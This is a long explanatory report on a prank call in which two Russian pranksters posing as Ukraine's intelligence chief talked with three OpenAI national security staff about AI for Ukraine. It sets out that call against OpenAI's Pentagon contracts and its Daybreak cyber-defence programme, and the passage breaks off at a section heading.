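# What OpenAI officials told the pranksters Vovan and Lexus in the call published in November 2026

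## Who took part, how the call was arranged and what record exists

In autumn 2026 Vovan and Lexus, two Russian comedians who make prank calls to public figures, held a video call with three national security staff at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. By their own account, the pranksters posed as Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. For 17 minutes the OpenAI staff talked about the AI tools Ukraine already had from the company, the tools it might get next, and possible offensive use, meaning attacks on an opponent's forces or systems. The pranksters posted the recording online on 11 November 2026. Sam Biddle reported on it the same day for the American news site The Intercept, in *Russian Pranksters Got Top OpenAI Officials to Open Up on Ukraine* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed to the site that the call was a prank.

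### Vovan and Lexus

Vovan is Vladimir Kuznetsov and Lexus is Aleksei Stolyarov. Kuznetsov, then working alone, became known in 2011 for a call to Vladimir Churov, who had just overseen a disputed parliamentary election as head of Russia's Central Election Commission. Posing as the senior official Arkady Dvorkovich, Kuznetsov almost convinced Churov that President Dmitry Medvedev meant to dismiss him. The two pranksters began working together in 2014. A year later they telephoned the singer Elton John, who believed he was discussing gay rights with Vladimir Putin, and in 2016 they reached Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Putin later apologised to Elton John and called the pair "harmless guys", according to a profile in Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024), a newspaper run by Russian journalists in exile.

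Vovan and Lexus have long favoured posing as Ukrainian officials. They spoke to Erdoğan as the Ukrainian politicians Petro Poroshenko and Arseniy Yatsenyuk, and in 2023 to Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, as President Volodymyr Zelensky. In February 2025, posing as members of Zelensky's staff, they spoke to the German politician Johann Wadephul for about 20 minutes about military support and the delivery of Taurus cruise missiles. The OpenAI call follows the same pattern. A supposed Ukrainian official approaches someone in the West who controls something Ukraine wants, and either a generous or a hesitant answer makes news in Russia.

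Whether the two work for the Russian state is in dispute. Biddle observes that their pranks have often matched Russian foreign policy priorities. EUvsDisinfo, the EU diplomatic service's project for tracking Russian disinformation, treats the calls as part of the Kremlin's information operations abroad. One of its examples is a call to Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, in which the two posed as advisers to the German chancellor and claimed that Berlin was ready to join a military strike on Iran. Cybersecurity researchers told the news agency AFP something similar in *Russia calling?*, published by the South China Morning Post, and the British government has made the accusation too. Both men deny it. Kuznetsov has said that he chooses his targets freely and does not work for hire, but that friends sometimes suggest whom to call next.

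The public evidence that the Russian state directs Vovan and Lexus is circumstantial. It is mostly their choice of targets and how warmly Russian state media receive the results. The pair have also said that they would never prank Ramzan Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya, or Patriarch Kirill of the Russian Orthodox Church. That would make sense if they were following state orders, but equally if they shared their government's outlook and knew who was off limits.

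Their purpose is easier to establish, because they have described it. "A prank is, after all, a joke," Kuznetsov told a magazine in 2016, in a remark quoted by Novaya Gazeta Europe, adding that the two used the technique for other, more necessary purposes. A week after the OpenAI recording came out, they gave an interview to Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti. In the version published by Вести.ru, the website of the state broadcaster VGTRK, as *Вован и Лексус рассказали, как разыграли руководство OpenAI*, they were pleased above all to have exposed a dispute inside OpenAI over military AI for Ukraine, and hoped that the company's "aggressive fervour" would now cool. (The Russian verb they chose, *poumeritsya*, looks like a pun on Umerov's name.) Whoever sets their agenda, they wanted the call to make OpenAI more cautious about helping Ukraine, and that affects how far their account of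 it can be trusted.

### The three OpenAI staff

Sasha Baker heads national security policy at OpenAI, Caroline Zier leads strategic initiatives, and Ben Crampton runs the company's national security work in Europe. Biddle counts all three among OpenAI's highest-ranking military and national security staff. Baker and Zier previously held high-level posts at the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. Crampton had worked in the European Union and the United Nations.

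Russian coverage describes some of these posts differently. Белкин (2026), in *Пранкеры Вован и Лексус выяснили, какую помощь OpenAI готовит Украине*, describes Baker with a Russian phrase that would normally mean deputy defence secretary, the second-highest post at the Pentagon. She had been deputy under secretary of defense for policy, a senior post but some way below that. Life.ru's *От защиты к испытаниям на взлом* (2026) describes Zier as Baker's deputy, citing the pranksters. Life.ru is a Russian news site that receives money from Russia's digital ministry. Its follow-up a week later, *Украинский чиновник помог Вовану и Лексусу разыграть руководство OpenAI* (2026), gives Zier the title that Biddle uses, which is the better one to follow.

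Two of the three had worked at the top of a department that deals with Ukrainian officials constantly, and the third had spent time in international organisations. Their familiarity with foreign governments may explain what happened better than inexperience would, since a call with a senior Ukrainian would not have struck any of them as strange.

### Which office Umerov held

Biddle calls Umerov the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, while Life.ru's article of 11 November calls him secretary of the National Security and Defence Council, the body through which the president coordinates security policy. Umerov has held both posts, one after the other. He had been defence minister, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine appoints new security, foreign intelligence chiefs* (2026), and became council secretary in July 2025, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2026). *Umerov officially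 appointed head of Foreign Intelligence Service, Klymenko takes over NSDC* (2026), by the Ukrainian broadcaster hromadske, lists three decrees that Zelensky signed on 3 August 2026. Decree 693 removed Umerov as council secretary, decree 694 gave that post to Ihor Klymenko, the former interior minister, and decree 695 put Umerov in charge of foreign intelligence.

Biddle is therefore right. Life.ru's first article used a title that Umerov had given up more than three months earlier. Belkin used the correct title the same day, and Life.ru adopted it on 18 November.

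If the pranksters introduced themselves as they later said, the three OpenAI staff believed they were discussing their company's technology with the chief of a foreign intelligence agency. Umerov's brief was wider than that title suggests. The Ukrainian outlet Центр журналистских расследований reported in *Зеленский назначил Умерова главой Службы внешней разведки, Клименко* (2026) that Zelensky had told him to keep working on the negotiations to end the war, drone deals with partner countries and a missile defence programme called Freya. RFE/RL adds cooperation with the United States, so a request from him for American AI would have been well within his job.

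The pranksters had also used Umerov's name before. In May 2026, when Umerov was still council secretary, they posed as him in a call to Deividas Matulionis, national security adviser to the president of Lithuania. They published the conversation on 1 July. Matulionis confirmed the call and insisted that he had disclosed nothing secret, according to Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters*. He knew the real Umerov personally and had still been "almost certain" that he was talking to him. razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It* (2026) states as fact that the callers had cloned Umerov's voice with AI, but this is based on Matulionis's own impression, and he had some reason to consider the imitation sophisticated because it had fooled him. He preferred to call the episode an operation by Russian special services. An adviser to the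 president of Estonia confirmed a similar call.

This earlier case makes OpenAI's mistake harder to excuse. If the pranksters did present Umerov as intelligence chief, the OpenAI call came after 3 August. By then it had been public for at least a month that Vovan and Lexus were impersonating him to Western security officials, and that their imitation was good enough to fool someone who knew him.

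### How the pranksters say they arranged it

The most detailed account of how the call was arranged is the one the two men gave RIA Novosti. They say they first contacted a high-ranking Ukrainian official in San Francisco and introduced themselves as Umerov. By their account, the official had been trying for some time to build contacts with OpenAI through the Ukrainian diaspora in California, and was already in touch with Baker, who had kept close ties with Ukraine since her years at the Pentagon. Believing that Umerov was on the line, the official set up the meeting with OpenAI. The pranksters say its purpose was for Umerov to persuade the company's leaders to give Ukraine not just standard civilian products but also frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and AI built for military use. The arrangements took several weeks.

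Vovan gave The Intercept a shorter version, which Wilkins (2026) summarises in *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials*, an article for the technology site Futurism. In this version, the two contacted a senior Ukrainian official working in San Francisco, who offered to arrange the meeting. Wilkins presents this as remarkably simple, which is slightly at odds with several weeks of preparation, but the two versions agree on the order of events.

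If the account is true, the deception had two stages, and the first mattered more. The pranksters had to persuade one official who badly wanted a senior figure from Kyiv to take an interest. The invitation then reached OpenAI from a real Ukrainian official, through a contact Baker already had. Her team would have had more reason to ask whether their acquaintance had checked Umerov's identity than to question it themselves, and people seldom ask an acquaintance that.

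Nearly all of this rests on the pranksters' word, and they have not named the intermediary. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, confirmed the prank to Biddle in a statement that does not cover how the meeting came about. The Ukrainian embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Biddle's request for comment. Вести.ru, Life.ru and ПРАЙМ's *Пранкеры рассказали, как украинский чиновник помог им организовать звонок OpenAI* (2026) all repeat one interview, and Vovan was also the source for The Intercept's version, so the number of outlets carrying the story does not make it more reliable. Outside evidence supports the claims that the call took place and that OpenAI accepts it was a prank, but not the pranksters' account of the approach to the intermediary, the earlier contact with Baker, the intermediary's motive or the weeks of preparation.

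The story is still plausible. Razomua.media lists intermediaries among the pair's established methods, along with forged letters and fake messenger accounts, and OpenAI was already working with Ukraine's government on cyber defence, so another approach from a Ukrainian official would not have seemed unusual. But the story also suits the pranksters. In it, a Ukrainian official is tricked into giving them access, and Kyiv is pressing for American military AI by every available route, a point the pair made explicitly to RIA Novosti. A forged email sent straight to Baker's office could have led to the same recording.

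Biddle describes a video conversation, but it is also unclear whether the caller's camera was on and, if so, whose face the three saw. The pair's earlier work gives no reason to assume that the camera was off or that the face was AI-generated. Stolyarov himself has appeared on video calls in disguise. He played Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, in 2021, and wore a false moustache for the call to Pahlavi. After the Volkov calls, some press reports described a deepfake, a video forged with AI, but the pranksters replied that they had used a look-alike.

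### The call to Jerome Powell

There is a better source than the pranksters for one of their earlier successes. In 2023 Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined a video chat with them, believing he was speaking to Zelensky. Jason Leopold, a reporter at Bloomberg News, wanted to know how an institution he called "normally hypervigilant" had fallen for it and whether anybody had vetted the callers. He requested the Fed's emails, text messages and investigative reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to US government records. The Fed at first refused to release anything of substance, citing law enforcement proceedings. Leopold filed again in February 2024 and received many more emails and the Fed's internal investigative report, which he described that June.

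AlterNet's *'A bit hairy'*, a summary of Leopold's article, takes its title from his description of how the exchanges had come to look to Powell's associates. They panicked when they realized they had been fooled. The summary gives little detail on the staff's checks, so it doesn't show whether they skipped a step or the pranksters got past it. It does show that a fake Zelensky reached the head of the American central bank. OpenAI's failure three years later therefore had a precedent at an institution with its own security staff and easy access to the rest of the government.

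Because the Fed is a public body, a persistent reporter could obtain its papers and compare them with the pranksters' version. The Act does not cover the emails of a private company like OpenAI, so reporters cannot check the OpenAI call in the same way. The story told to RIA Novosti will probably remain the fullest one available unless OpenAI publishes the findings of its own investigation or the intermediary comes forward.

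### The recording and its wording

The pranksters posted the recording on their Telegram channel, as Belkin reports, and on the video platform Rumble. They made it themselves and decided what to release. In 2022 they released only clips of their call to the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, and it is not certain that the 17 minutes are the whole of the OpenAI call. In the statement, Evans did not dispute any of the remarks attributed to the three, though OpenAI would have had good reason to point out any invented or spliced sentences it had found. It is reasonable to take the words on the recording as genuine and to be more careful about anything that depends on what came just before or after them.

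Nobody has given the date of the call. Several facts narrow it down:

- Umerov became head of foreign intelligence on 3 August, and the pranksters say that they used that title.
- Crampton mentions on the recording that Ukrainian specialists had already used Daybreak Blue, the defensive version of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, which the company opened to Ukraine's government in September.
- OpenAI told The Intercept on 11 November that it had begun to investigate the call "weeks ago".

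The call most likely took place in late September or October. It could have been earlier, since some Ukrainian specialists may have had the tool before the government's access became public. Waiting some weeks to publish would be normal for the pair, who held back the Lithuanian conversation from May until July.

No full transcript is in circulation, and the quotations in the press come from two sources. Biddle quotes the staff in English. Life.ru printed quotations in Russian and credited them to the pranksters' team. Its article appeared at 12:24 Moscow time on 11 November, more than 14 hours before The Intercept's, so for most of that first day news readers read the English-language conversation in the pranksters' own Russian translation.

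Some of the English in later coverage may have been translated into Russian and back. In Biddle's article, Crampton's remark about attitudes inside OpenAI to offensive use begins with "a general reluctance on the part of many people". Wilkins has Crampton say that "many of the company's leaders would not want" the technology put to such use. This version is blunter and close to Belkin's Russian summary, in which not all of OpenAI's leaders support AI in offensive operations. Most likely, somebody translated the Russian back into English. Wilkins also quotes other sentences exactly as Biddle does, and the article doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of quotation.

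Where the versions differ, Biddle's wording is more likely to be what Crampton actually said. Life.ru gives some passages only in Russian, including Crampton's description of Daybreak Red, the more advanced version of the programme, and a comment by Zier on hardware security keys. An English translation of those passages can be trusted for its general sense, but only the recording can support an argument that depends on a particular word.

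## OpenAI's military work and its help to Ukraine before the call

OpenAI banned military use of its technology until January 2024. By autumn 2026 it had a contract to supply models to the Pentagon's classified networks and had offered its cybersecurity tools to Ukraine's government. OpenAI had announced most of this itself, so readers can judge how much of the recording was new.

### The end of the ban and the Anduril partnership

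Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". That month the company rewrote the policies and removed the phrase. Biddle, who reported on the prank call almost three years later, noticed the change. OpenAI kept its ban on using the models to develop weapons or hurt people, but argued that some national security work fitted its mission, citing a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. OpenAI's public case for military work began with cyber defence, which later became the main subject of its dealings with Ukraine.

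Several OpenAI employees have said that the Pentagon used the company's models while the old ban was in force, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and its own Pentagon contract, which offered a way round OpenAI's terms. Other developers were also moving towards defence work. *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) described leading AI firms pursuing the US military as a customer, some after revising their internal rules or making exceptions to them.

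In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American company that makes military drones and systems for stopping them. OpenAI's models were meant to help those systems detect hostile drones, assess the danger and respond in time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the partnership as a way to protect American troops. Software that helps stop drones is still part of a weapon system, so the partnership made sense under OpenAI's rules only if the company treated protection differently from attack. Crampton made much the same distinction when he told the false Umerov about attitudes inside the company.

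### The 2025 contract

In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The following month the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards with the same ceiling to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, so OpenAI may have earned less.

OpenAI said officials planned to use its models for tasks such as data analysis and cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The contract documents describe a wider project. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, which the site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military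 advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

The four companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon. It could brief them on its missions, threats and plans for AI, and they would comment on its strategy in return. Their engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations, and forecast the risks of their own future models. The stated purpose, in language shared by the contracts, was to refine the models for problems in "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

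Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working in lockstep with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers confirm that they worked closely together. They are weaker evidence that the work involved killing, because "autonomous systems" could mean armed or unarmed drones, and the government blacked out its descriptions of the items it later added to the contracts. Still, OpenAI's own announcements in 2025 gave too narrow an idea of the work.

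### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to commercial AI models. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. The Pentagon wanted the technology for "all lawful uses", which Albergotti says meant that OpenAI could not add its own restrictions, whether on moral grounds or because it thought the technology unsuitable for a task.

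In mid-June ChatGPT was still not on GenAI.mil. OpenAI said it would arrive in early July and handle sensitive but unclassified work, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). By then OpenAI had also agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, which had caused far more trouble.

### The agreement on classified systems

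OpenAI reached the classified agreement on 27 February 2026, just after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. Anthropic had refused to put its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from government use. A federal judge overturned that decision in August.

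OpenAI said that it had secured the same two protections and a third. It published its terms on 28 February in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which gives three "red lines":

- "No use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance." This limit protects people in the United States and Americans, and does nothing for foreigners.
- "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input.
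- "No use of OpenAI technology for high-stakes automated decisions", with social credit systems as the example.

OpenAI relied on more than the contract to enforce these limits. It would run the models only in the cloud, so nobody could install one on a drone or other device in the field. It would keep control of its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around a model, and update it as it saw fit. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance would stay involved. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

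The published clause on weapons is looser than the red line. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause also refers to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which regulates such weapons but does not prohibit them. The contract partly addresses this problem by referring to the laws and policies as they stood in February 2026, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the cloud-only arrangement excludes. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, since it cannot connect to a data centre, but it is less reassuring for weapons that stay connected.

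Most of the public criticism was about surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI announced added wording that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic spying on US citizens and residents. The wording also covers personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The next day SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision.

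Brad Carson, an under secretary of the Army in the Obama administration, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that he did not believe the contract contained the promise about intelligence agencies. He thought it implausible that OpenAI's models would be kept out of urgent analysis for the war with Iran, as such a promise would require. He also doubted that the Pentagon would count it as "surveillance" if a model compiled dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson has a stake in the dispute, since he co-founded a political group that favours AI safety regulation and receives some of its money from Anthropic.

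A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI objected that the word "intentionally" would let the department collect Americans' data and later call it an accident. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, believed OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract. He thought the company might have accepted limits it knew were meaningless, or might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon.

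"We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," Altman wrote in a post quoted by Space War, and he promised the amendments that followed. OpenAI still defended the substance of the contract. It said that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract and OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent it anyway. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work, refused to publish the full text and wrote that she was not "obligated to share contract language". She also claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to gather or analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the government, including the Pentagon, doing this. Her mistake was awkward for OpenAI because the company was asking people to trust its reading of a contract they could not see.

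The Intercept later obtained a redacted copy of the amended contract of 27 February. It includes a section headed "System Oversight", which is consistent with OpenAI's claim to have negotiated safeguards, but the government blacked out every word beneath the heading. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the comparison is limited because the government had yet to hand over those companies' contracts for classified work. OpenAI had presented its cleared engineers as a safeguard, but the amendment also provides for them to help the military install and use the system, and allows their deployment to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

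None of the three red lines distinguishes between attack and defence. An American officer could ask an OpenAI model to help plan an air strike without crossing any of them, as long as the strike was lawful and people made the decisions. OpenAI had accepted, at least in the published terms, that its own government might use the technology offensively. The reluctance Crampton described on the recording was therefore not a general rule against helping armed forces to attack.

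### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 a new dispute began over what the Pentagon had wanted from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on contract document P00003, which expanded the 2025 deal. Under it, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", among other things. The document defines these as models made for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". AI models decline some requests on safety grounds. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, refused to help The Intercept's reporters rank targets for drone strikes. The document gives no examples of the requests that the Mission Models should stop refusing.

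A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version of P00003. Evans, OpenAI's spokesperson, said that version did not contain the phrase. "OpenAI has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates,'" he told the site. He said that the released document was an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it before the two sides signed.

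The government's account changed as the reporters asked questions. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When the site asked about P00003, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested the document might be a draft but was not sure what it was. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days after the first exchange, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Another Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

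OpenAI's explanation is more likely to be correct. It is specific, the Pentagon eventually supported it, and an office that processes hundreds of pages for a lawsuit can easily release the wrong version. But neither side had produced the final text when the article appeared. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models", but the government redacted all of its contents, so outsiders cannot tell what replaced the disputed wording. The Intercept disclosed in the article that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to be cautious about its tone, though the documents and most of the contradictory statements came from the government.

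Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon asked for models that would seldom refuse. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something narrower, such as not refusing routine military questions just because they mention weapons. OpenAI had already made that kind of adjustment for cybersecurity specialists. In June 2026 it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted security companies and researchers, and advertised the new version as "more permissive", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The company was willing to reduce refusals for users it had checked and work it had approved, but its public position in the Pentagon dispute was that it would not promise a customer minimal refusals in general.

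### The general rules on weapons and harm

OpenAI's usage policies apply to its services generally, alongside any separate agreement with a government. The version that took effect on 29 October 2025 prohibits violence and the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones. It also prohibits breaking into or damaging other people's computer systems. National security and intelligence work requires OpenAI's review and approval. OpenAI revises these policies from time to time, so the wording may have been somewhat different at the time of the call.

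The ban on weapons in the 2025 version does not distinguish offensive from defensive use, so it covers a missile that shoots down a drone as well as one that hits a barracks. The rule on computer systems comes closer to making the distinction, because it depends on whose system is involved. Testing one's own network is acceptable, but breaking into an enemy's is not. For anything military, much depends on the review, so a Ukrainian official could not have learned from the policy alone whether OpenAI would help with a particular project, and had good reason to ask the company directly.

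### How Daybreak works

Daybreak, the programme at the centre of OpenAI's work with Ukraine, grew out of an effort to give security specialists stronger tools than the public gets. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) described a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, based on the principle that many defenders should have advanced tools but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Daybreak applies the same principle. Daybreak Blue runs on OpenAI's mainline models, while Daybreak Red uses specialised models for more sensitive work and requires further approval.

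OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) and Axios' account of the company's cyber model describe the main tasks, which fit together roughly as follows:

1. A defender gives the model the code or configuration of a system that they have permission to examine. The model reads through it, including old code that the current staff may not know well, and picks out the parts that matter for security.
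2. The model looks for likely weaknesses. It can also analyse suspicious activity that may point to an intrusion.
3. The defender uses the model to validate each finding, meaning to check that the weakness is real. This saves a small team from spending days on false alarms.
4. The team ranks the confirmed weaknesses and starts with the most dangerous.
5. The model drafts a patch, a change to the code that removes the weakness.
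6. The team tests the patch and confirms that it has closed the gap.

OpenAI gives the example of its response to attacks on American water systems. It offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. Their teams reviewed code, validated findings, wrote patches and confirmed the fixes while the water kept running. The company has also published a design for what it calls a "Defense Factory", in which AI agents run this cycle continuously and prepare tested repairs for review.

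The third step is the most similar to an attack, because often the surest way to prove that a weakness is real is to exploit it in a test environment. Axios reports that the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which measures how well an AI agent can reproduce known weaknesses, while the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. An attacker would value the same skill. Whether the tool is defensive depends on who uses it, on whose system and with what permission, so OpenAI checks applicants and limits Daybreak to authorised work.

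By early September 2026, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. OpenAI said these included cybersecurity companies, law enforcement and "defense organizations". On 3 September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, starting with American water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and other services with small security budgets. It planned to extend this to partner countries "in the coming weeks".

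### The September agreement with Ukraine

OpenAI was already supporting civilian projects in Ukraine. On 7 September, OpenAI's *Supporting independent journalism in Ukraine* (2026) announced AI training for the country's independent news organisations, run with two press associations. A Ukrainian education technology centre was also one of 12 winners of an OpenAI grant programme, and would study how technology affects learning in wartime. UNN's *Ukraine to receive grant from OpenAI for safe AI-assisted learning* attributes this news to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which also became OpenAI's partner for Daybreak.

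The Daybreak agreement followed on 23 September, when OpenAI announced that it would offer the Government of Ukraine access to the programme "to support the cyber defense of civilian infrastructure". OpenAI and the ministry would give Ukrainian teams tools to find software weaknesses and to develop and test repairs more quickly. The access is free and includes a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a BBC report cited in *Ukraine is already on the front line* (Stan, 2026). The name suggests that this is a general model rather than one of the specialised cyber models, which would fit Crampton's remark on the recording that Ukrainian specialists had used Daybreak Blue.

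OpenAI said the teams would protect "civilian infrastructure", a broad term, and gave examples of what Russia and others had attacked. Ukraine's national response team for cyber incidents, CERT-UA, handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems, energy and telecommunications. Power grids and telephone networks serve soldiers as well as civilians, so protecting them also helps the war effort, though this is very different from giving the army AI to use in battle.

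OpenAI's representatives nevertheless described the agreement in military terms. "Ukraine is already on the front line, and its defenders need support now," Baker said, in a statement that Stan quotes. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's work with governments, said that protecting civilian infrastructure meant defending it against "both physical and digital attacks". Daybreak deals only with digital attacks, but Russian missiles and drones also strike Ukraine's infrastructure, so a Ukrainian official could reasonably have taken Osborne's remark as an opening to ask what else OpenAI might do.

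Baker made the announcement with Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in New York. Her work with Ukrainian diplomats based in San Francisco was therefore public by late September, and anyone planning to impersonate a Ukrainian official could have read about it. The announcement is not evidence of who the pranksters' intermediary was.

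This agreement had a civilian purpose, but defence organisations already used Daybreak, so OpenAI could have offered it to Ukraine's defence ministry without admitting a new kind of customer.

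## What was said about offensive military use and defence ministries

On the recording, the caller posing as Umerov asked for AI that could help Ukraine attack. Crampton answered warmly, promised nothing specific and said that many people at OpenAI had reservations. The OpenAI staff also described a new relationship with Ukraine's defence ministry, and Baker mentioned contact with the Pentagon about helping Ukraine.

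### The question and Crampton's answer

The pranksters told the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) that the intermediary sent them a briefing before the meeting (*两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能*, 2026). They said it was in Ukrainian and that its title referred to introducing frontier AI models for Ukraine's national defence. That title is broad enough to cover everything an army does, but it does not mention attack. If the briefing is genuine, a Ukrainian official put military AI on the agenda, but the pranksters may have added the question about offensive use themselves.

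The screen showed only OpenAI's Crampton, Zier and Baker, according to 红星新闻, and the caller kept his camera off throughout. Zier told him that it was good to hear his voice again, even though she could not see him. She may have thought she had spoken to Umerov before, which would be plausible for a former Pentagon official, or she may only have been polite.

The caller then asked whether OpenAI could provide Ukraine with offensive military AI services. Biddle describes the question as one about "selling" them. Both accounts paraphrase the caller, so it is unclear whether he meant drone software, hacking tools or help choosing targets. These would raise quite different problems for OpenAI, and the vagueness of the question made it easier to avoid a specific answer.

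Crampton replied that there was "no question" that OpenAI wanted "as deep a relationship as we possibly can with Ukraine". He added that it might not be possible to "get to where we want to be straight away". "Where we want to be" most naturally means a closer relationship with Ukraine. But the caller had asked about offensive AI, so a Ukrainian official could reasonably have understood Crampton to mean "not yet".

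### The remark about reluctance

Crampton then spoke of "a general reluctance on the part of many people", in Biddle's English quotation. The accounts in other languages, and one of the English ones, differ over what these people were reluctant to do and what Crampton's team was doing about it. The Russian and Chinese wording below is translated into English.

| | Wilkins (English) | Belkin (Russian) | 红星新闻 (Chinese) |
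|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Direct quotation | Paraphrase | Direct quotation |
| Who has reservations | "Many of the company's leaders" | Some leaders, since "not all" are in favour | Quite a few senior people |
| What they object to | Use in "offensive military operations" | Use of AI in offensive military operations | Using the technology too deeply in military settings |
| The line between offence and defence | It "can be quite conditional" in certain situations | It can be *uslovnoi* in certain circumstances | No such remark |
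| The team's role | "Our task is to explain" this | No such remark | No such remark |

The Russian paraphrase makes the reluctance sound weaker than the English does. If "not all" leaders support something, most may well support it, whereas a "general reluctance" among "many people" sounds like the prevailing view. A Russian reader would have thought OpenAI was closer to agreeing than Crampton suggested.

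The Chinese quotation is very close to the opening words that Biddle gives. Both include "general" reservations and a large number of people, which suggests that the reporter worked from the English audio and not from the pranksters' Russian text. If the rest of the Chinese sentence is equally close, Crampton's colleagues were uneasy about going too far into military work of any kind. That would include much non-offensive work, such as software for planning supplies at the front.

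The most important difference concerns the sentence about the team's "task", which Wilkins takes to mean that OpenAI's national security staff are there to ease executives' doubts about military AI. If Crampton said it, he was telling a foreign intelligence chief that his team was trying to win over its own bosses. If he didn't, he was only reporting that colleagues had doubts.

The word "conditional" is another sign that Wilkins's version passed through Russian. An English speaker would be more likely to call the line between offence and defence "blurred" or "thin". The Russian adjective *uslovny*, which Belkin uses, often describes a boundary that exists mainly by convention, and "conditional" is the first translation in many dictionaries. Belkin's article does not mention a task. Translators seldom add a whole clause by accident, so that part must have come from somewhere else, perhaps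 from a longer Russian version of the quotation.

Crampton therefore probably said something about explaining the problem to colleagues. Whether he called it the team's task is less certain, because "we have to explain" or "part of what we do is explain" could easily become "our task is to explain" when translated into Russian and back. The sentence also leaves unclear who needs the explanation. It is most likely the leaders mentioned just before, but explaining a difficulty to them falls well short of persuading them to supply offensive AI. Advising executives on hard cases is an ordinary part of a policy team's work. The claim that Crampton's job was to persuade the leadership is Wilkins's interpretation and should not be quoted as Crampton's own statement.

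### The disagreement inside OpenAI

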